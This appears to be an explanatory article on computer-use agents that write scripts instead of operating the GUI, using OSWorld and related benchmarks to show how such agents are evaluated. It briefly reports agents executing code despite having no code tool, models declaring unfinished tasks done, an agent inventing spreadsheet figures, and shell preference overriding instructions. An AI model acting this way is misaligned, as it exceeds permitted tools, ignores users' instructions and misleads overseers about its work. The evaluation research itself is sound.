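# AI agents that write scripts instead of using the interface, and how to evaluate them

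## How computer-use agents act and how they are scored

A computer-use agent is a language model connected to a computer that it can observe and operate over many steps. It can often reach the same result in different ways. In one task from OSWorld, a popular test of such agents, the agent has to fill every blank cell between B1 and E30 of an open spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. One agent works through the graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, menus and buttons that a person sees. It clicks on each empty cell, types the value, and saves the file at the end. Another agent finds out which file is open, then writes and runs a few lines of Python that fill the gaps in the file directly. The research organisation Epoch AI, which reviewed OSWorld task by task, uses this example and notes that the benchmark would not penalise the Python route, so both agents earn the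 same score if their files are correct.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop whether it clicks or writes Python. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a documentation page for developers, describes the steps. A developer sends the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with one or more requests, such as taking a screenshot or left-clicking at given coordinates. The developer's software carries out the requests on the machine and sends back the results, which the model uses to make its next requests. The loop ends when the model replies with plain text and no further requests. The model never controls the computer directly, because software always turns its requests into mouse movements, keystrokes or commands.

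The model knows the state of the machine only from the results that come back. In *OSWORLD*, the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark, Xie, Zhang and colleagues gave their agents two main kinds of observation, a screenshot of the whole desktop and the accessibility tree. The tree is a structured text description of the screen that operating systems and browsers produce for assistive technology. Each node describes one element, such as a button or a table cell, by its type, text, current state and position. A raw tree usually runs to more than a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so the researchers kept only the type, name, text, position and size of the visible elements. Because the text includes positions, a model can aim a click from the tree alone.

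Either way, the agent gets only a partial view of a single moment. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, a study of how fast these agents work, that computer-use software typically takes two or three seconds to go from an action to the next screenshot. When they cut the delay to a few milliseconds, the average time OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took per task rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds. In one run, the agent opened a "Save As" dialog, received a screenshot taken before the dialog had appeared, and asked for another one almost six seconds later.

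### Action spaces and harnesses

The action space is the set of actions that an evaluation lets the agent take. In OSWorld it covers everything a person can do with a mouse and keyboard, plus three special actions, WAIT, DONE, and FAIL. The agent uses FAIL to declare a task impossible. Xie and colleagues built this action space in two versions. In one, the model chooses from a fixed list of action types, such as CLICK or TYPING, and fills in the details. In the other, the model writes Python code that calls pyautogui, an open-source library for controlling the mouse and keyboard from a program. They mostly used the pyautogui version because it takes fewer words to explain in the prompt.

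That choice makes it harder to tell how an agent solved a task. Because the prompt told the model to answer each observation with one or more lines of Python, even an agent that only clicked and typed, as a person would, wrote code at every step. A line like `pyautogui.click(300, 540)` differs only in notation from the structured left-click request in Anthropic's toolset. The practice continues in OpenAI's developer guide, which offers both structured actions and model-written code and recommends code for GPT-6 Astra.

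An agent can therefore write code without scripting the task, so it helps to ask what the code operates on. Python that sends a click to a point on the screen still goes through the spreadsheet program's menus and cells, while Python that opens the workbook file and changes the values bypasses the program. Some cases fall in between. According to OpenAI's guide, one piece of model-written code can combine actions with loops and conditions, so a single reply could click down a whole column with no further decision by the model.

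An agent limited to mouse and keyboard inputs can still write and run programs. One of the example actions that Xie and colleagues give is the key combination Ctrl+Alt+T, which opens a terminal on Ubuntu. A terminal is a command-line interface (CLI), a window where the agent can type commands and programs as text and run them. The OSWorld prompt even included the administrator password. Epoch AI found runs in which models whose setup included no tool for executing code still downloaded Python packages for editing spreadsheets.

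The software around the model, which supplies its tools, prompts and observations, is called the harness, and it strongly affects which routes are available to the agent. Anthropic's example request adds a text editor and a command-line tool to the screenshot and mouse tools, and the documentation describes this as the typical combination. When Aggarwal and colleagues tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, its command line was on a separate machine, and they instructed the agent in the prompt to reach the task's desktop only through the supplied interface. Of the two setups, only Anthropic's can let the agent use the command line to access the spreadsheet file directly.

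The harness also affects scores. Aggarwal and colleagues ran the model GPT-5.6 Luna on the same fifty OSWorld tasks, once through Codex and once through a simpler harness that calls OpenAI's API directly. At the lowest reasoning setting they tried, Luna scored 75.6% in Codex and 61.8% in the simpler harness. At the medium setting, it scored 67.6% in Codex and 75.6% in the simpler harness. Some apparent model failures are caused by faults in the software. The same researchers found a harness that scrolled up when the model's command was to scroll down, and an input system that typed ">" instead of "<", which can ruin a formula or a shell command.

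An agent's trajectory is everything it observed and did during a task. People often measure trajectories in steps, but steps are an imprecise unit because many harnesses let the model send several actions in one reply. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged about 20 actions per task in 7 batches. When Aggarwal and colleagues made it look at a new screenshot after every action, it needed 16.5 batches instead of 7 and 183 seconds instead of 127, and its score did not change.

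### The formal picture

Aggarwal and colleagues define a task in a way that fits nearly all benchmarks of this kind. A task is a set of four things, (E, s₀, p, V):

- E is the environment, for example a virtual machine with its applications.
- s₀ is the initial state of that environment: which files exist, which windows are open.
- p is the instruction, in ordinary language.
- V is the verification function, which produces the score.

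The agent receives p and a series of observations, and acts until it stops or runs into a limit. That leaves a trajectory τ and a final state sₜ, and the score is

r = V(τ, sₜ).

Xie and colleagues use a more complex formal model, a partially observable Markov decision process (a standard model of acting in a world that one sees only in part), but their reward function also returns the score, a number between 0 and 1, at the last step.

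The trajectory τ includes the agent's route, meaning the clicks or the script it used. Many verification functions ignore τ and decide success by inspecting the computer after the agent has finished. Such a function is called a final-state checker, and it satisfies V(τ, sₜ) = f(sₜ). Any two trajectories that end in the same state therefore receive the same score. If clicking and scripting produce the same final state on the spreadsheet task, they tie because of how V is defined, so the tie is not evidence that the two methods are equally good.

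Real checkers inspect only a small part of the final state, so they can miss differences in the rest of it. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to update a bookkeeping sheet from a folder of receipts. The checker compares particular cell ranges in the workbook with those in a reference copy. An agent that scripted the task might leave behind a newly installed Python package and a stray program file, which an agent that used the interface would not. The two agents would still get the same score as long as the checked cells match.

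An evaluation can also take the route into account through E or p. It can restrict E so that certain actions are impossible from the start. It can also name the route in p, but this achieves little if V still depends only on the final state. In one OSWorld task, the user asks the agent to force-quit a frozen word processor from the command line. A final-state checker can establish that the program is no longer running, but not how the agent closed it, unless the method happened to leave a trace.

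V can instead use its first argument, the trajectory. Two of the benchmarks that Aggarwal and colleagues ran, CUA-World and MyPCBench, do this with a trajectory judge, a model that grades the record of the agent's work against a checklist. The record shows whether the agent clicked or wrote a script, but both kinds of agent will get the same marks if the checklist mentions only results.

There are good reasons to score the final state. In an example from an evaluation guide by Anthropic's engineers, an agent announces that it has booked a flight, but the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. Xie and colleagues were concerned instead that earlier datasets of recorded demonstrations assumed a single solution for each task, when most computer tasks can be done in several ways. A checker that looks only at the final state gives equal credit to a keyboard shortcut,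 a menu command, and a Python script, whether or not its designers had scripts in mind.

### OSWorld

OSWorld is the main example because much of the evidence about scripts and clicks comes from it. Its tasks run on a virtual machine with Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and use ordinary free software: the LibreOffice suite, the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email client, the VLC media player, the image editor GIMP, the code editor VS Code and the system's own utilities. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building the tasks, largely from online questions and tutorials. Many tasks begin partway through a piece of work, with the relevant file already open. About a quarter of all tasks involve more than one application.

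The full *OSWorld* set has 369 tasks. Eight of them depend on Google Drive and often fail to start properly. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, says on the *OSWorld* website that evaluators may leave those eight out, and most do, so they use 361 tasks.

Each OSWorld task has its own checking script, built from a set of 134 evaluation functions. For browser tasks, the script may read the stored cookies or the current page's address. For some VLC and GIMP tasks, it reads the program's configuration file. For office documents, it mostly opens the saved file and compares it with a reference version. It reads spreadsheets with openpyxl, a Python library that can also edit them, and Epoch AI saw agents use the same library to do the tasks. OSWorld makes one exception to scoring only the final state. Thirty of the original tasks are impossible, usually because the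 software lacks the necessary feature, and the agent succeeds on these by declaring failure as its last action.

In 2024 Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt every task, using software they had not studied beforehand, and the students completed 72.36%. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 12.24%, working from the accessibility tree without screenshots. Agents that had only screenshots completed at most 5.8%. Agents also tended to do better on operating-system tasks, where a command line is often the natural tool, than on office tasks, which require long sequences of clicks. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the best models have since passed the students' score. That score was not the highest possible, however, and Epoch AI assumes that the students' failures came from a mixture of ambiguous instructions, limited motivation and broken tasks.

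In July 2025 the benchmark's makers released a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people worked through some 300 reported problems in roughly two months. Websites that the tasks relied on had changed, some instructions were ambiguous, and some checkers rejected correct work. One task about changing the background in VS Code counted as impossible until models solved it with an extension the team had not considered. The repairs mostly made the checkers accept a wider range of results, though a few narrowed the instructions, for example by requiring the agent to use only GIMP's built-in features.

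The revision replaced the old version in place, and many people still call it "OSWorld", so a score is hard to interpret without its date. XLANG Lab says its policy was to repair the checkers and leave the instructions alone wherever possible, but Epoch AI counts changes to most of the instructions in the July release and to another tenth of them since. On either account, scores from 2024 and 2026 come from somewhat different tests.

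A successor, *OSWORLD 2.0* (June 2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. It gives partial credit through an average of 27 checkpoints per task. It still applies these checkpoints to the final state, expressly so that different valid ways of working can earn credit.

Another benchmark from the same month, *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), starts from the opposite concern, that an agent should not be able to succeed using only one interface. It has 114 tasks, each designed to require both GUI and CLI work within a single trajectory. Command-line agents get a screenshot tool and a small set of mouse and keyboard actions, and a trajectory judge grades the record of the work along with the result.

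## What counts as writing a script instead of using the interface

An agent scripts part of a task if, during the task, it writes a program that carries out that part without the model choosing each step as it happens. This definition is based on what the program did rather than which tools the agent used, because Python code can send clicks, and a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal. It applies to parts of a task because many runs are mixed. For example, an agent might find the right file by looking at the screen and then write a script to edit it.

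People often conflate three questions: where the program acts on the computer, when the decisions are made, and who wrote the program. They don't need to be separated in the most familiar case, where the agent writes a program that runs with no further input from the model and changes a file without going through any window. They do in other cases, because a program can click buttons and an agent can start a program that a person wrote. The definition above specifies who writes the program and when the decisions are made, but not where the program acts. A script may therefore go through the interface or bypass it, and only a script that bypasses the interface literally replaces it. The definition doesn't require honesty either, so a program that fabricates a screenshot is still a script.

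### One task by both routes

In the OSWorld task about blank cells, the agent has to give every empty cell in B1:E30 the value of the cell above. If there are only a few gaps, clicking on each one and typing is quick enough. For larger tables, *How to Fill Empty Cells with Value from Above or Below* (2023), a tutorial for LibreOffice Calc, describes a faster method that uses spare columns. Adapted to this range, and assuming that columns G to J are free, it goes like this:

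1. Click on G2 and type `=G1`.
2. Drag the corner of G2 across to J2 and then down to row 30, so that every helper cell refers to the one above it.
3. Select B1:E30 and copy it.
4. Right-click on G1, choose Paste Special, tick "Skip empty cells" and confirm.
5. Copy G1:J30 and paste it back onto B1 as values, without the formulas.
6. Delete the helper columns and save the file.

A reply in the LibreOffice forum thread *Does Calc has such special option as there is in Excel* explains how the method works. At first the helper cells all show 0, because they lead back to an empty cell. The paste then overwrites some of the formulas with real values. The formulas beside the gaps remain, and each now shows the value above it. According to an earlier reply, a search can select all the blank cells at once, but Calc can't enter a formula in all of them at once, which is why the method needs helper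 columns.

That comes to around twenty clicks, drags and key presses. A script that does the same job with openpyxl can be this short:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

path = "/home/user/data.xlsx"
book = load_workbook(path)
sheet = book.active
for col in range(2, 6):          # columns B to E
    for row in range(2, 31):     # rows 2 to 30
        cell = sheet.cell(row, col)
        if cell.value is None:
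            cell.value = sheet.cell(row - 1, col).value
book.save(path)
```

Suppose column B begins with six made-up entries. The script handles them from top to bottom:

| Cell | Before | What the script does | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Region | Nothing, since the loop starts at row 2 | Region |
| B2 | North | Leaves the value alone | North |
| B3 | (blank) | Copies B2 | North |
| B4 | (blank) | Copies B3, which by now contains "North" | North |
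| B5 | South | Leaves the value alone | South |
| B6 | (blank) | Copies B5 | South |

The script has to loop from top to bottom. If it worked upwards, it would reach B4 while B3 was still empty, copy nothing, and leave a gap.

The script makes a small decision for each of the 116 cells in its loop, but the model had to make several larger ones before writing it. It had to find out which file was open, because the instruction does not name one, and it had to choose the sheet. In the script, `active` means the sheet that was in front when someone last saved the file, which may not be the one on the screen now.

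The script also tests only for cells with no content, so it skips cells that look blank on screen but contain a single space or a formula that displays nothing. Merged cells cause the opposite problem, because openpyxl reports every cell in a merged block as empty except the top left one. It raises an error if a script tries to write to the cells it reports as empty.

The benchmark's designers had already chosen the range for the model. XLANG Lab lists "Fill all blank cells" among the ambiguous instructions it dealt with in its 2025 repairs, since it could mean every empty cell or only those in a particular range. The version of the task in *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a similar benchmark for Windows, gives no range. A model that scripts that version has to turn "all the blank cells" into row and column numbers itself, because without some limit nothing would stop the script at the bottom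 of the table.

The script changes the file on disk, but the open Calc window still shows the old contents, so the model also has to deal with that copy. *HybridCUA* (2026), a project on agents that combine the GUI with the command line, includes instructions for this situation, under which the agent edits the file, reads it again to check the result, and stops. The agent must not press Ctrl+S in the window, restart the program or accept an offer of document recovery, since any of these can bring back the old version. Someone who used the helper columns would not have this problem, because the window would hold the new version and Ctrl+S would be the correct last step.

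### Where the program touches the computer

The openpyxl script edits a file directly, but an agent could script the same task in several other ways. The closest to ordinary clicking is a program that sends mouse and keyboard events, looping over the gaps to click on each cell and type the value. Calc treats these events like a person's, so its usual behaviour applies, including converting typed text that looks like a date. The program also depends on everything being in the right place when each event arrives. OSWorld's own setup code has this weakness. To put the cursor on the ninth line of a document before one task begins, it presses the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. XLANG Lab explains that this works only if the word processor has finished loading and the cursor starts on the first line, and that dependencies of this kind caused setup failures in several tasks.

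A program can find a button on a web page through the page's structure, for example by its label, without knowing its position on the screen. Playwright is a widely used library for this. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4, it described two separate strengths: writing code with libraries like Playwright, and issuing mouse and keyboard commands in response to screenshots. A Playwright script only partly bypasses the interface, because it doesn't need a picture of the page but still uses the website's buttons and forms.

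Many applications also accept commands directly from programs through a programming interface (API) or a built-in macro language. Microsoft's sample page *Fill a Value Down into Blank Cells in a Column* contains a short Excel macro that does nearly what the OSWorld task requires. It selects the blank cells in column A, gives each one a formula that points to the cell above, and then replaces the formulas with their values. Excel itself does the work and calculates the formulas, without opening a menu or moving anything on the screen. The code editor VS Code similarly accepts commands from the terminal. Epoch AI points to an OSWorld task about installing an extension, which an agent can do through the editor's menus or with a single terminal command, `code --install-extension`, followed by the file's location.

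A script that edits a file directly bypasses the application, so anything the application would have done to the file does not happen. For example, openpyxl does not calculate formulas. If a script writes `=B2-C2` into a cell, the saved file contains the formula but no result, and a program that reads only stored values will find none for that cell. *HybridCUA* therefore instructs the agent to do the subtraction in Python and write the number.

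A solver is the kind of script that interacts least with the application. The agent reads a problem from the screen, writes a program to work out the answer, and enters the answer by clicking. Solvers matter most for puzzles, such as those that make up the benchmark LongPuzzleBench. The run looks like ordinary interface use because the agent clicks real buttons. By the definition above, the agent used a script to find the moves and the interface to enter them. If the puzzle was meant to test planning, the agent scripted the part being tested.

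These places also give access to different information. For WeaveBench, Li and colleagues list 19 basic operations that they consider each tied to one channel. An agent can trace a program's calls to the operating system only with command-line tools, and some evidence exists only after an application draws it on the screen. An agent that uses a script to bypass the interface misses this on-screen evidence unless it also takes a screenshot.

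### When the decisions are made

An agent that clicks decides as it goes. If M is the model, p the instruction and o₁ to oₜ the observations so far, its next action is

aₜ = M(p, o₁, …, oₜ).

With a script, the model writes a rule g in advance, and the program applies the rule to whatever it reads at that moment, xₜ:

aₜ = g(t, xₜ).

In the blank-cells script, xₜ is the content of one cell and of the cell above, and g is the "if" statement.

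People call such a program deterministic, meaning that the same input leads to the same actions and no model is involved while it runs. The input includes everything the program reads, so a script that checks the clock or a live website can act differently tomorrow and still be deterministic. A script that sends each row to a language model for classification is not deterministic, even if the agent wrote every line. Models usually choose with some randomness. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran the models in *OSWorld-MCP*, a version of OSWorld with extra tools, at a temperature of 1.0. At that setting, a model samples from its range of likely outputs, so it may click in two different places when given the same screenshot twice.

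A deterministic script can carry out a fixed sequence, in which g depends only on t, or it can branch on what it reads. Two example instructions in *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of training tasks for computer-use agents, show the difference. One asks for a thin black border around the table in B2:F18, which a script can apply without reading any cells. The other asks the agent to highlight the cells in a revenue column that fall below the column's average, so the script has to read the numbers, calculate the average and test each cell. Both scripts are deterministic, but the second may highlight different cells if the revenue figures change.

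A fixed sequence of clicks is hard to classify. When a model sends several actions in one reply, the later ones run before it has seen the effect of the earlier ones, so under a strict definition, three clicks in one reply are a very short script. For *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) manually grouped the actions in each OSWorld task that someone could perform correctly from the same screenshot. For example, someone can usually click on a text field and type into it without checking the screen in between. It seems sensible to count such groups as using the interface, since the model picked each action individually from what was on the screen. If the program uses a loop, a condition or a calculation to determine the actions, it is a script. This line is partly a convention, so anyone who counts scripts in an evaluation should state where they drew it.

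Programs that run for a long time are harder to classify. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 14 agents in a shared survival game for seven hours. Each agent used a different model in the same coding harness. An agent could send its character's actions one at a time, or write programs that ran inside the game and kept running between calls to the model. Such a program could have the character gather wood until its energy ran low, eat, and then continue. When something went wrong, the model could read the record and rewrite the program.

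These programs receive only the information available to the character, and the game checks their actions against the same rules as direct ones. They meet the definition of a script because the agent wrote them and the model does not choose each step. But the model keeps returning to revise them, so it was still in the loop over the seven hours as a whole. Whether the agent's play counts as scripted therefore depends on the stretch of time in question. An hour of gathering wood by program is scripted, but the model decides when to stop gathering and build a house. Calling the whole run deterministic would also mean little, because 13 other agents were changing the same world.

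Lin and colleagues report that the stronger agents relied more on programs and advanced in bursts once a program worked, while the weaker ones mostly issued commands step by step. Gemini 4 Argon took 1,935 actions to finish a 37-piece shelter and lock its door; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 13,117 and placed one piece. But the number of actions is not a reliable sign of whether an agent relied on programs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the most, 18,439, and came third. The researchers did only one run and did not test the same models without hosted programs, so the experiment cannot show how much of the success came from scripting.

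### Who wrote the program

An agent can also fill the blank cells with a program that someone else has prepared. Jia and colleagues gave their agents 158 ready-made tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software. One, `fill_blank_down`, fills the blank cells in chosen columns with the value from above. Calling this tool does not count as writing a script, although the spreadsheet may end up identical to one filled by a script. The agent has to recognise that the tool fits and name the right columns, but someone else has already decided how to test for blanks and which way to loop.

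The history of these tools shows that we can't tell from code alone whether an agent wrote it during the run. Jia and colleagues first asked OpenAI's model o3 to write code for every OSWorld task. They kept the 72 solutions that worked, had o3 package them as tools, and added 192 more from existing collections. Reviewers then removed duplicates and tools that suited only one task. The next model could then call tools that o3 had originally written as scripts to solve tasks.

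Tool calls also let the model choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. Jia and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to turn an image of a receipt into a PDF. It called a conversion tool on `receipt.jpg`, but the call failed because no such file existed. The agent then listed the folder, found an image named `OIP.jpg`, and called the tool on that instead. Without a branch for the missing file, a script would have stopped with an error, and the model would have had to write a new version.

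Tools differ in how much of the work they do for the agent. *GTA1* (2025) presents a GUI agent, yet its prompt requires a tool called `set_cell_values` for every change to values or formulas in a spreadsheet. The tool saves the agent from clicking on cells, but the agent must still supply their contents. On the blank-cells task, the model could read the table from a screenshot and work out that B3 and B4 should both say "North". The `fill_blank_down` tool would determine those values for the agent, and the openpyxl script does so with code the agent wrote. An evaluator testing whether the model can follow a column down a page would learn something from the first run but very little from the other two.

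A recorded macro differs from both a script and a tool. A person performs the task once while software records the clicks and keystrokes, and the software later replays them. The sequence is usually fixed, and the person made all the decisions while recording. *OSWorld-Human* contains a minimal sequence of human actions for every OSWorld task, and software that replayed one on an unchanged machine could complete the task without any model. If the blank cells were in different rows, the replay would type values into the wrong places, while the openpyxl script would adapt. But an agent that recorded its own clicks and replayed them on thirty similar files would be scripting, because it would have produced the program during the task and would no longer be choosing each step.

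### Counting scripts in real runs

Counting an agent's tool calls by name is the simplest way to measure how much it uses the interface, but results from WeaveBench show that the count can be far off. Li and colleagues reviewed all 10,873 active tool calls that GPT-5.5 made on the benchmark, where it had both a shell and dedicated GUI tools. Counting by tool name classified 33.9% of its work as GUI work.

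Many of the shell commands operated the desktop. GPT-5.5 ran gnome-screenshot from the shell 2.2 times as often as it used the screenshot tool. It also controlled the mouse and keyboard from the shell 521 times, using pyautogui and the Linux utilities xdotool and wmctrl. When Li and colleagues reclassified these commands by function, the GUI share rose to 62.9%.

The higher figure better reflects where the agent directed its actions, but it combines looking at the screen with acting on it. Taking a screenshot counts as GUI work, even though it changes nothing. If both percentages refer to the same 10,873 calls, the reclassification moved about 3,150 of them, and the 521 mouse and keyboard commands make up only about a sixth of that number. An agent could take hundreds of screenshots to check its work and still make every change by editing files.

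Neither percentage measures how much GPT-5.5 scripted. If the model clicks a button with a one-line xdotool command, then looks at the result before deciding what to do next, it has only clicked, even though it did so through the shell. A command that clicks forty buttons in a loop is a script that goes through the interface. The reclassified count would include both as GUI work from the shell. To separate them, someone would have to read each command and check whether it contains an action the model chose or a rule for choosing actions.

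## Why agents write scripts, and how scripts compare with clicking

GPT-5.5 tends to use the shell, and other agents also lean towards code. The most obvious reason is that a click usually takes another model call and another screenshot to process, while one script can make hundreds of changes in a single call.

### Why code suits these agents

Fewer steps also leave fewer chances for a mistake. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its steps are independent, and it never recovers from an error. It finishes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.98, that is 82% for ten steps and 55% for thirty. Real agents notice and repair many of their errors, so the formula underestimates their success rate, but long runs do fail more often. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found this on OSWorld, although part of the effect must come from hard tasks needing more steps.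 A loop in a script fails differently because it applies the same rule to every row. If the rule is right, every row comes out right, but a wrong rule can ruin a whole column in a moment.

Language models are also trained on far more prose and code than recordings of people using computers. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents may be better at editing a design by writing a program than by adjusting what is on the screen.

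Weak vision no longer explains much of why agents write scripts, at least for the strongest models. Li and colleagues sorted 1,735 failed WeaveBench runs by three frontier models and attributed fewer than 4% to misreading the screen. In some of the failures they read by hand, the agent didn't use its GUI tools even though the task called for them. The researchers suspect that training has given models a preference for the shell that is too strong for a mildly worded instruction to override.

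A script is also easier to correct and reuse. When a Python script fails, the error message normally identifies the line. When a click misses its button, the model gets a screenshot that shows no change and has to work out why. Once a script works, someone can run it on next month's file without calling a model.

### From arithmetic to whole websites

Language models were writing programs to solve problems before computer-use agents existed. In 2022, Gao, Madaan and colleagues introduced program-aided language models (PAL). Given an arithmetic word problem, the model wrote a short Python program instead of working out the answer in prose. An interpreter then ran the program, so the model had to set up the calculation but not do the arithmetic.

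CodeAct, which Xingyao Wang and colleagues published in 2024, extended the idea from producing answers to taking actions. Agents of that period usually requested one tool at a time in a fixed format. A CodeAct agent wrote Python that could call several tools, loop over their results and store values for later. It saw the output or error message before writing more code.

CoAct-1, from August 2025, brought free-form code to the desktop with a team of three models. An Orchestrator (OpenAI's o3) reads the user's goal and a screenshot, and assigns each subtask to one of the other two models. The Programmer (o4-mini) writes Python or shell scripts and can revise them for up to 20 rounds. The GUI Operator, a model that OpenAI trained for computer use, works from screenshots for up to 25 steps. The Programmer and the GUI Operator start each subtask with no memory of earlier ones, and the Orchestrator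 receives only a summary of what happened and a new screenshot.

CoAct-1 scored 60.8% on OSWorld, against 56.0% for the best rival that Song and colleagues list. They also ran it with only one of its two workers:

| OSWorld tasks | Code only (%) | GUI only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40.9 | 43.5 | 64.8 |
| Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC | 16.2 | 58.8 | 66.5 |
| GIMP and VS Code | 53.1 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
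| Operating system | 62.5 | 79.2 | 75.0 |
| Several applications | 29.6 | 35.7 | 47.9 |
| All | 35.7 | 50.7 | 60.8 |
| Average steps | 1.1 | 11.2 | 10.2 |

The most interesting result is on office tasks, where neither worker alone reached 45% but the two together reached almost 65%. Coding and clicking must therefore have suited different tasks or different parts of the same task. The apparent loss on operating-system tasks is one task out of 24. The table doesn't isolate the effect of coding versus clicking, because the Programmer and the GUI Operator were different models. The GUI Operator was a specialist in clicking and the Programmer was a small general model, so the GUI Operator's higher score is only weak evidence that clicking works better than coding.

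By March 2026 one model, GPT-5.4, could both write scripts and click through an interface. OpenAI reported that it scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified using screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

*Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, describes a web agent of the same name from Microsoft Research that gives the model only a terminal, with no mouse. To visit a website, the model writes a Playwright script that launches a browser. It can open several browsers at once, discard one and start again, and take a screenshot when it needs one. Only a folder of code and logs persists from step to step. The harness is about 1,000 lines of code.

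Models often marked unfinished tasks as done, so Webwright accepts "done" only after the model has run its final script in a fresh folder, with logs and screenshots, and judged the result a success. Long coding sessions also overflowed the model's context, so the harness condenses the history every 20 steps.

Lu and colleagues tested Webwright on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 live-website tasks graded by a language model. It scored 86.7% with GPT-5.4 and 84.7% with Claude Opus 4.7. On Odysseys, which has 200 longer tasks across several sites, GPT-5.4 scored 60.1% with Webwright and 33.5% without it. Some of that 26.6-point gain may not come from writing code, since a final self-check and a condensed history could also help an agent that clicks.

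The Online-Mind2Web result is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues report that Webwright clearly beat their own screenshot-based agent using the same model. Yet OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on that benchmark from screenshots alone, six points above Webwright. Whether scripting or clicking appears better can therefore depend on which clicking agent is used in the comparison. OpenAI's result doesn't show that clicking is better, because the harnesses differ and the grading may too.

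Reuse is a stronger argument for Webwright than its scores. Webwright cost an average of $2.37 per task with GPT-5.4 and $6.09 with Opus 4.7, which is a lot for filling in one form. But the finished script can become a command that takes arguments, such as a different date. Lu and colleagues gave such commands to Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model, and found that it could choose the right ones and complete tasks. They also note that websites change and scripts can fail without any error, so someone has to test the library of scripts and remove those that no longer work. Clicking and typing need no such library and work on any interface a person can use.

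### How often agents choose programs

CoAct-1 and Webwright were designed to write code, so they can't show what agents do when they have a choice. Wang and colleagues studied that question by giving people and agents the same 16 tasks. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each task, and ran four agent set-ups on all 16: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, from checking attendance records to designing a logo. All the agents could click and type as well as run commands.

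To compare the recordings, the researchers cut each one wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged the fragments that belonged together into steps and labelled each step with its goal. At the level of these steps, people and agents worked similarly. They matched on 83% of the steps, almost always in the same order.

Agents used code 93.8% of the time, even for slides and graphic design, where people mostly used visual software. When the researchers compared the work in finer steps, agents matched 34.9% of the steps of people who used code and 7.1% of the steps of people who did not.

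The test environment may have raised the 93.8% figure. It supplied Python, a command line and a set of work websites, while the freelancers could use any professional software they liked, so the agents had less to click on. "Programs" is also a broader category than scripts. For a company landing page, one agent wrote HTML and another called an image generator, and both seem to count. Still, the pattern held for the general-purpose agents as well as for OpenHands, which leans towards coding.

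Agents were faster and cheaper than people but made more mistakes. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. A freelancer charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's. Agents had trouble reading scanned bills, and in one case filled a spreadsheet with invented figures instead. They also struggled to convert the formats they write easily, such as Markdown and HTML, into Word and PowerPoint files.

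Part of the gap arises because agents don't look at their work. Someone who builds a slide by hand sees each change as it happens, while a program can finish a deck that nobody has viewed. Wang and colleagues saw people check their work more often when a program had produced it. They also found that agents neglected fonts, colours and layout. They studied agents from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would certainly do better on the same tasks, but an agent that writes a script still doesn't see the result unless it asks to.

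### OSWorld without a screen

Wang and colleagues let each agent pick its tools, so their results mix the effect of scripting or clicking with other differences between people and agents. Li and colleagues better isolated that effect in a side experiment to WeaveBench. They tested two GPT-5.5 agents on OSWorld, both at the medium reasoning setting. One saw screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. The other never saw the screen and acted only through the shell and code, in a coding harness called OpenClaw. The environment, tasks and instructions were the same, and the prompts differed only in how they described the tools. They excluded the eight tasks that depend on login credentials.

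The agent that never saw the screen passed 79.1% of the tasks and took 14.3 steps on average, compared with 77.3% and 29.0 steps for the vision agent.

| Application | Shell and code: passed (%) | Shell and code: steps | Vision: passed (%) | Vision: steps | Difference in passes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP | 57.7 | 17.9 | 42.3 | 24.7 | +15.4 |
| VS Code | 82.6 | 7.0 | 72.7 | 13.8 | +9.9 |
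| LibreOffice Impress | 89.4 | 12.1 | 82.6 | 27.7 | +6.8 |
| VLC | 76.5 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 13.3 | +5.9 |
| Chrome | 72.5 | 24.2 | 70.2 | 28.2 | +2.3 |
| LibreOffice Calc | 91.5 | 9.8 | 89.4 | 30.3 | +2.1 |
| Operating system | 70.8 | 6.6 | 69.6 | 10.6 | +1.3 |
| Several applications | 79.2 | 16.4 | 83.7 | 42.3 | −4.5 |
| Thunderbird | 73.3 | 19.7 | 78.6 | 27.9 | −5.2 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 78.3 | 11.3 | 87.0 | 27.6 | −8.7 |
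| All | 79.1 | 14.3 | 77.3 | 29.0 | +1.8 |

A gap of 1.8 points is six or seven tasks out of about 360, which chance could easily produce. Most of the rows for single applications cover few tasks. The GIMP figures fit 15 and 11 passes out of 26 tasks, and the Writer figures fit 18 and 20 out of 23. The Thunderbird figures fit 11 out of 15 and 11 out of 14, which would mean that both agents passed the same number of tasks and the vision agent leads only because one of its runs is missing.

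In Calc, the two agents were almost equally accurate, but the vision agent took about three times as many steps. The ratio is approximate because Li and colleagues counted model calls for one agent and computer-use turns for the other. In Chrome and VLC, writing code saved few steps. A web task often requires waiting for one page before dealing with the next, and code doesn't remove the wait.

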